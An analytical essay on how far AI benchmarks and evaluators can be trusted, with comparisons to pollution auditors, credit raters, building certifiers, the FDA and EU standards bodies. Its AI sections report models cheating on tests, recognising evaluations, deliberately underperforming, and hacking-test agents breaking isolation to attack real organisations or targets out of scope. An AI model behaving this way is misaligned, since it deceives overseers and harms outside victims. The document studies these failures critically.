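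Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also contained a penalty on steep curves, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. It made every curve too shallow. This raised the time horizons of the strongest models, because there were few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. For example, if a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and there are no results for longer ones, the formula gives a time horizon of 8 hours when β is 1, but 11.3 hours when the curve is shallower and β is 0.8. The correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR had been publishing time horizons for a year by then, and it doesn't say in its account of the mistake who noticed it or how.

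The same account describes other weaknesses, some of which matter more than the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR replaced its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours instead of rising, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference comes from having so few tasks.

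Uncertainty about the human times adds to the problem. METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It estimated the rest, and about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR published a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), but a chart with one dot for each model makes that range easy to overlook. In January 2026, one of the measure's creators complained that many people overstated its precision (METR, 2026).

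Scores on other tests also depend on the method. A model that writes code needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best score on that test had risen only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so testing two models with different scaffolds could easily reverse their order.

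By June 2026, METR could no longer give a reliable time horizon for the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating meant exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of a task. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

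| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure measures how often the model does the work properly, and may underrate a model that could have done so but took a short cut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided. Leaving the attempts out removed all the results for several of the longest tasks, which were the most needed for estimating a strong model's ability.

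METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared with it, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own results and partly on the assumption that Sol followed the trend, which an independent test should check.

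### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. Evaluation awareness is harder to fix than a wrong answer key, because correcting the questions doesn't remove it. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of test conversations on every traditional test they examined. Suppose a model with that recognition rate behaves badly in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. It would behave badly in only 0.011% of test conversations, so the test would understate the true rate by a factor of about 90.

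This is close to a worst case. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and one that does may still behave the same way. But Apollo Research found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed, so the worry isn't purely theoretical.

Evaluators notice evaluation awareness mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning and says it avoids training the model on how that reasoning looks, because that could teach it to hide its intentions. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents, so METR thought the monitoring would probably also catch worse misbehaviour.

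METR found visible misbehaviour reassuring, and warned that if later models misbehaved much less, it might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound as long as METR doesn't assume concealment, since a fall in recorded misbehaviour could also mean that the models had improved. More of the same tests would not show which explanation was right. METR thinks that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

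### Tests that attacked real organisations

Some tests harmed people who had no part in them. An attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

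Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malware from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack may have led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

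The delay matters because a hacking test can keep doing harm until someone stops it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days after it ended, while Anthropic disclosed its faulty tests more than three months after the earliest of them. Victims have a strong reason to investigate a break-in, but they may be unable to tell that it came from a test. The developer can find this out from its own records if it thinks to check them.

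Evaluators can measure the same danger without a live target. UK AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked targets outside the limits of the test, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation is less realistic than a live test, and a model may recognise it. But a model that exceeds its instructions in more than a quarter of runs is poorly suited to a live test that relies on instructions to protect outsiders.

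### Which errors come to light?

The audits of coding tests suggest that evaluators find errors that make models look bad more easily than errors that make them look good. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its first audit because o3 had trouble with them. Unfair tests reject correct work, so they were likely to be in that group. If a test accepts incomplete work, models can pass it, and the problem is probably among the 362 that nobody audited. If 9.4% of those 362 had tests that were too lenient, the proportion that engineers found in SWE-bench Pro, that would be 34 problems, worth up to 6.8 points to a model that hadn't solved them.

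The same bias can affect a search for wrong answers in a test's answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and examined 69 disputed ones. The official answer was wrong in 63 cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. This method finds errors efficiently, but it would miss any question where the models had learned the same wrong answer as the key, and those are the questions where an error raises their scores.

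But the record as a whole is more mixed than this argument predicts.

| Fault | Effect on strong models' scores | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified | Too low | Slow progress, then an audit of failures |
| Memorised repairs in SWE-bench Verified | Too high | Success on almost impossible problems |
| Copied repairs in SWE-bench Pro | Too high | An audit of successes |
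| Errors in FrontierMath | Too low | An AI-assisted review |
| Penalty in METR's calculation | Too high | Not stated |

Three of these five faults raised the scores of strong models, so evaluators do find errors that inflate scores, but usually somebody had to examine successes or notice one that looked impossible. METR routinely checks for cheating, using programs to flag suspicious runs and several people to review them. Many benchmark makers publish scores without any comparable check. Auditing a random sample of passes alongside the failures would be a simple improvement.

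Finding errors in tests also depends heavily on AI models themselves. FrontierMath's human reviewers missed most of its errors, which an AI-assisted review found. OpenAI also used AI agents to examine SWE-bench Pro, and notes that such faults are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Such reviews help with old tests, but neither people nor models can yet check the hardest new ones well, so those tests will be the least reliable when people most want their results. Models that help to write, solve and check a test could also share a mistake that none of them would detect.

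Defenders of AI evaluation can reasonably argue that published corrections are a sign of a healthy field, and that a field with none would be more worrying because its errors would probably still be there. OpenAI publicly withdrew its own recommendation. Epoch AI kept the old version of FrontierMath available and reported how many problems it had changed. METR corrected a mistake that had made the strongest models look better than they were, then published a long search for other mistakes.

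The reply is strongest for METR and Epoch, which looked for faults in their own best-known products. It is weaker for SWE-bench. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that researchers had warned for years in peer-reviewed papers about contamination, wrong answers and models that match patterns without understanding. The industry acted on this information only when a developer's own audit prompted it to. Ganhotra argues that no ranking deserves trust unless its makers publish their audits, the hidden requirements of their tests and a separate score on any cleaner set of problems.

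Nearly all these corrections concern things such as answer keys, code or formulas, which anyone with access can recheck with the same result. The break-ins are an exception, and real victims exposed at least one of them. None of the corrections overturned a verdict that a model was safe to release, because evaluators have no answer key to check such a verdict against.

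## How do pay and blame bias evaluators?

A pollution auditor is easier to check than an AI evaluator, because anyone who doubts the auditor's report can remeasure the factory's pollution. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and found that auditors' honesty depended heavily on the terms they worked under.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could check the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take the readings,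 so some auditors were presumably making them up.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called backchecks. In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy as well. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

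Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited factories under the old system. The table gives the results for airborne particles, where "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

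Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The auditors also reported some very clean factories as just under the limit, probably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring.

The new system reduced false passes by 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued, as the last row of the table shows.

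About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the drop in false passes, because a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts, but many of them remained above the limit.

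The researchers tested all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay may have had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at factories under the old system, which suggests that they had begun to expect checks there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other to work. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor facing backchecks would still gain from being known as lenient, because factories would keep choosing lenient auditors.

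Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but still had no on-site rechecks four years later. The experiment had never tested that combination.

### When does an honest report pay?

Let *g* be what an evaluator gains from a false pass, including future contracts and the money saved by skipping the work. Let *q* be the chance of being caught and *L* the loss if that happens. On average, a false pass earns *g* − *qL*, so telling the truth pays when

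*qL* > *g*

The loss must be more than five times the gain if *q* is 20%, and more than a hundred times the gain if *q* is 1%.

Under Gujarat's old system, an auditor caught filing a false report could be put out of business. But the regulator believed the reports were useless and barely reviewed them, so the chance of being caught was close to zero. The new system used random assignment and fixed pay, so auditors had less to gain from a false report because their fee no longer depended on the verdict. Backchecks raised the chance of being caught, and better pay gave auditors more to lose.

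Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the readings. If an auditor faced a 20% chance of a backcheck, and every backcheck exposed invented readings, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 130,000 rupees for honesty to pay. That is nearly three times the new fee, before counting any bribe. In practice the penalty would have to be larger, because pollution varies from day to day and two readings can differ even when the auditor is honest. The researchers therefore averaged the differences over many readings before deciding which auditors were accurate.

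The condition describes a calculating evaluator, but people can also favour a client without realising it. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The threat of a penalty may do little to correct a bias the evaluator can't see. This is probably a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for Gujarat's auditors, because judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate leaves more room for wishful thinking than reading a pollution meter does.

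### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to default. Investors used to pay for these judgements, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) estimates the effect of the payment model by comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. They rose only for bonds that offered S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter most.

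But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and it interprets the rise in S&P's ratings as a sign of better information. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. It found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Differences in skill between agencies can outweigh the effect of who pays them.

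Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a fund that already owns a bond gains if its rating goes up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings were biased towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

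The evidence of inflated ratings is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many loans together and divide the income into slices. Investors in the top slice get paid first, so it usually carries the best rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They had one agency's model results, so they could compare the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

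On average, the agency's AAA slice was 12.1 percentage points larger than its model implied. Of these adjustments, 84% were upwards, whereas analysts with good reasons to depart from the model would probably adjust down about as often as up. The fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model received the largest increases, from 42.6% to 69.4% on average. The fifth with the largest share, about 85%, received almost none. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which suggests that the analysts weren't adding useful information that the model lacked.

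The agency's model gave similar results to the Gaussian copula, the formula that underestimated how many investments could fail together. Investors in these CDOs therefore relied on a flawed method and on adjustments that made its results even more favourable. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and default standards, the AAA slices would have been rated only BBB on average.

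Their comparison doesn't prove that the agency inflated ratings to win business. But a bank arranging a CDO could try out the agency's software before asking for a rating, and if it disagreed with the agency, it could pay a small fee and go elsewhere. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings upwards when a competitor made more lenient assumptions, as one would expect if they feared losing the customer.

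Incompetence could also explain part of the failure. Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that S&P kept ratings too high in 2007–09 when it was only monitoring existing products and had no new fee to win. It concludes that the analysts lacked skill. That is plausible, but an agency may also resist a downgrade to avoid exposing an earlier mistake.

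### Does competition help?

Competition usually gets customers better service, but when customers choose who evaluates them, better service may mean an easier pass. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

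The incentive condition shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency's future business is worth 100, a false pass gains it 5, and giving one carries a 10% chance of being caught and losing that business. The expected loss is 10, so the agency does better by being honest. A competitor then enters and halves the value of the future business to 50, which cuts the expected loss to 5. The competitor also makes it easier for unhappy clients to leave, so the gain from keeping one with a false pass rises to 10. The agency now does better by giving the false pass.

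The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Competition probably doesn't always lower standards, but these studies give little reason to expect it to raise them when issuers choose the agency.

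### The certifiers behind Grenfell Tower's cladding

In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had been dishonest about fire safety. It also strongly criticised the organisations that had tested and certified their products.

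The British Board of Agrément, whose certificates many builders relied on, had certified Grenfell Tower's cladding panels. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had withheld tests showing that the panels burned much more dangerously when folded into the box-like shape later used on the tower. The Grenfell inquiry found that the Board was too willing to accommodate customers because it had failed to manage the conflict between keeping them and examining their products rigorously.

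The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, tested a wall that included insulation made by Celotex. Celotex had added fire-resistant boards at critical points to make sure the wall passed, but the laboratory's report didn't mention them. The inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit, and that Celotex used the result to sell the insulation for tall buildings.

The UK Accreditation Service assesses whether certifiers are competent, but the inquiry concluded that it had relied too much on their candour and cooperation. This extra layer of assessment therefore did little to raise the chance that certifiers' failures would be caught.

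The inquiry had documents and sworn testimony that academic studies of ratings usually lack, so it could describe how particular failures occurred. But it investigated these organisations because of a disaster, so we can't infer from its findings what share of their other certificates were wrong. It found incompetence as well as commercial pressure, and a certifier with no financial conflict might still have missed some of the manufacturers' deceptions.

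### Can reputation keep evaluators honest?

Defenders of paid evaluators reply that an evaluator's reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument for rating agencies, whose business depends on investors' trust. On this view, the loss in the incentive condition is the evaluator's entire future income. The same paper found that issuer-paid agencies improved when regulation threatened their market power, so they seem to respond when they have something to lose.

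However, a large loss deters only an evaluator who might get caught, and the people who rely on ratings may not notice a bias. Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* reprints the summary of a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared S&P's ratings with Egan-Jones' own. The gap was larger where S&P's conflict of interest was worse, for example when a company had a newly appointed chief executive. Bond yields showed no sign that investors had allowed for this. Egan-Jones sells competing ratings and so has a reason to publicise the study, but the evidence on yields doesn't depend on whose ratings were more accurate.

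Punishment can also come late. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage investments. S&P settled for nearly $1.4 billion in 2015, about eight years after the boom in these investments ended. A company that discounts future losses at 10% a year would value a loss eight years away at less than half its size. An analyst who expects to leave before then might ignore it.

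An evaluator's bias also depends on whose good opinion it needs. Becker and Milbourn (2009) argue in *Reputation and competition* that concern for reputation at least partly sustains the quality of ratings when there are few agencies. But Duflo and colleagues point out that Gujarat's auditors had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency, because factories chose them. An evaluator may need to seem strict to the public and lenient to clients. If only clients can see how it behaves, its reputation for leniency will probably affect its income more than its reputation for strictness.

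### Blame and the drug regulator

A salaried official has no client to please but can still skew a decision to avoid blame. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, the victims may be identifiable and have lawyers and support in Congress, while people who die because it delayed a good drug usually don't know that the drug would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he couldn't find any congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that the hearings criticising approvals were too numerous to count.

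Suppose a drug has a chance *p* of being harmful. Approving a harmful drug brings the regulator blame *H*, and holding back a good one brings blame *D*. A regulator who only wants to minimise blame approves the drug when

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a regulator gets equal blame for approving a harmful drug and for rejecting a good one, it approves any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. If approving a harmful drug brings nine times as much blame, the regulator approves only drugs with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. When both mistakes do equal harm to patients, the regulator then rejects every drug with a 10% to 50% chance of being harmful, even though approving them would do more good than harm on average.

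Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. They found that this was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment. The best figure there would be between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual standard was somewhat too lenient, and the best figure would be between 1.2% and 1.5%.

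Fear of blame alone can't explain both errors, since a regulator who feared only wrong approvals would be too strict about both diseases. A better explanation is that the regulator applies the same convention to very different diseases. Different assumptions about the costs of disease and treatment would change the exact figures, but not the argument for accepting more risk when patients have no other option.

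Since a change in US law in 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years. This suggests that the earlier delays did more harm than good, though understaffing may have caused the delays as much as fear of blame did.

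Deadlines gave the regulator more reason to avoid delay, which may have led it to approve some drugs too soon. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Patients can also press the regulator not to delay when they know what they are missing, as AIDS activists did when they protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

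Government AI institutes probably face pressures much like the FDA's. If they pass a model that later contributes to a disaster, they will have to explain why, whereas people who would have benefited from a model they rejected may never know. But a developer whose model is held back knows what it has lost and can complain publicly, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. A contractor that depends on the developer for work has even more reason to fear raising a false alarm. Fear of disaster and fear of losing a client bias evaluators in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

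### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math test. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had solved under 2% of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

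Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. It had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the problems, and it held some problems back to check. But a verbal promise is weak protection against contamination. The late disclosure also meant that mathematicians couldn't consider the funding when deciding whether to contribute.

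Later events don't suggest that Epoch favoured its funder, OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, since the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or used a different version of it. The errors that Epoch later corrected in FrontierMath had also made models look worse at mathematics than they were, which a developer funding the benchmark would not want.

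Epoch had a conflict of interest because OpenAI funded it, and OpenAI's access to the answers created a separate risk. Even if OpenAI never misused the answers, its funding could still have influenced Epoch's other decisions.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can't weigh a conflict of interest they don't know about. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it described nine things, including its methods, its limitations and the integrity of the process, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid.

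The average score for integrity was 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only three of the 20 reports gave details of how the evaluators were selected, what conflicts of interest they had or what contract they worked under. Those details were mostly about people hired to take the tests for comparison with the models, not about the evaluators. All three reports came from developers. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes each scored zero.

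Those seven reports were not necessarily biased, because Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed. An evaluator who admitted a serious conflict would have scored higher than an independent one who said nothing. Some organisations, such as METR, also publish their funding elsewhere. But a reader of a single report can't tell who paid for it or whether the company could have stopped its publication. Developers have had little pressure to require this information, since only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study called for it.

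Money can influence an assessor in less obvious ways than a fee. Koivula and Tlaie note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many assessors are small enough to depend on a few AI companies. Some of their staff may still own shares in a former employer, or may hope to work for a company they now assess. Koivula and Tlaie want companies to pay into a common fund that would choose the assessors. Even an evaluator who takes no payment may need a company's permission to test its models, which gives the company influence too.

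### Do evaluators gain from raising alarms?

The incentive condition applies to false alarms as well as false passes. An evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe might raise money more easily after an alarming result. One that sells monitoring software, as Apollo Research does, might find more customers. If the developer then holds the model back, the evaluator is unlikely to be proved wrong, so even a small gain could reward exaggeration.

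Critics have accused METR of opposite biases: closeness to AI companies, which would make it too lenient, and a commitment to warning about AI, which would make it too alarmist. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider established evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on the dangers of AI.

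Some evaluators have personal connections to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to test the companies' models.

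METR's answer about funding addresses only one of the charges. Refusing the companies' money doesn't remove any pressure from donors, and the timing of Christiano's appointment doesn't show whether anyone expected it during the investigation. But METR has published several results that an alarmist organisation might have preferred to avoid. It reported that AI slowed experienced developers down, corrected a mistake that had exaggerated the abilities of the strongest models, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. A few examples can't rule out bias in METR's choice of topics or wording, but they count against the claim that it simply reports whatever sounds most frightening.

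A conflict of interest doesn't reliably predict a verdict. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, discloses that S&P had paid James as an expert in lawsuits about its ratings. The article still attributes some of S&P's overly favourable ratings to ratings inflation. Readers should know about such payments, but they still have to check whether the work is wrong.

The studies that demonstrated bias all compared a judgement with a separate assessment of the same thing. Duflo and colleagues had a second measurement of the same pollution, Griffin and Tang had the rating agency's own model, and Jiang and colleagues had another agency's rating of the same bond before and after S&P changed who paid for its ratings in 1974. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI evaluators. Apollo Research's change to a for-profit company could provide one, much as S&P's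 change did. Since the AI models have also changed, researchers would need verdicts on the same models from an evaluator whose funding stayed the same.

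## Why do standards bodies deliver late or weak standards?

A mistake in a technical standard affects everyone who relies on it. In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law (the "presumption of conformity"). A weak standard can therefore protect bad products, and a late one leaves companies to work out for themselves what the law requires.

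### How Europe makes a standard

A harmonised standard starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests it from one or more of the three organisations that EU law recognises for this work. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations of national standards bodies. They set up a technical committee, the national bodies send experts to it, and small working groups write the drafts. The experts' employers usually pay for their time.

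The experts work by consensus, which means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. CEN and CENELEC revise the text, their national members vote on it, and the Commission assesses the result. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years to keep, change or withdraw it.

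In February 2026, the European Commission explained its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but don't write the text. They will assess AI standards against a checklist: the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Officials can apply these criteria by reading the standard. None of the criteria requires evidence that products built to the standard cause less harm, and such evidence usually doesn't exist at that stage because companies haven't used the standard yet.

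### Who can afford to take part?

A European standard takes about six years on average to develop, according to Commission figures reported by the Romanian news site Prompt Media (2026). An expert who spends one day a week on it for that long works roughly 270 days, which at €600 a day costs €162,000 before travel. A company can treat this as a cost of selling its product, and having an employee on the committee may save the company an expensive redesign. A consumer group gets no such return and has many other products to follow.

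The EU pays some groups to take part. Each year it gives an average of about €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million, covers work on all European standards, not only those on AI. The Commission reports that EU money offsets most of these groups' costs, but it acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold them back. ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work, but ANEC has experts in every working group, and Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for risk and quality management.

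Once the experts are in the room, consensus tends to favour wording that nobody minds. Imagine ten interests choosing between "no more than 2% of decisions may be wrong" and "the error rate shall be appropriate to the intended use". If each has an 80% chance of accepting the first rule, independently of the others, the chance that all ten accept it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If each of the ten members has a 99% chance of accepting the second rule, there is about a 90% chance that all of them will. A committee that can overrule two objectors would adopt the precise rule about 68% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on how the chair interprets "consensus".

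Committee members bargain with each other, and vague wording can also have a good reason. An error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender may be disastrous in a medical device, so a single limit for both would be a bad rule. But under a vague rule, the company decides what is appropriate, and the auditor can only judge whether that decision was reasonable.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, said that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce (Euronews, 2025). He added that an AI system could carry the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules, and still be biased.

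### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A committee can avoid most arguments about numbers by writing a management-system standard, which tells a company how to organise its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known one for AI. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct what falls short. The company pays an outside certifier to check that it does these things. Certifiers normally repeat the full audit every three years and make shorter visits in between. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers.

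The company also has to monitor its AI systems, but it chooses what to measure and sets its own targets. For example, one bank's AI system might wrongly reject 2% of good loan applicants and another bank's 12%. Both banks can get the certificate if they have set a target, measured their results and written a plan to improve, and a customer who compares their certificates will see no difference.

Procedures still have some value. A bank that keeps no record of complaints can't learn from them, and an auditor can check its procedures before anything has gone wrong. But to find out whether certification reduces harm, someone would have to compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies. The standard doesn't require anyone to collect that data.

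The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided against this because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their purposes and their definitions of "risk". The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own goals or even an opportunity, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A lender could therefore satisfy the standard by managing a risk to its reputation well, even where the Act is meant to protect the person who was refused a loan.

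### The random-number standard that NIST kept

Even a precise standard can be dangerous, and a standards body may keep it after learning why. Encryption relies on secret numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006, NIST, the US standards institute, recommended four methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications.

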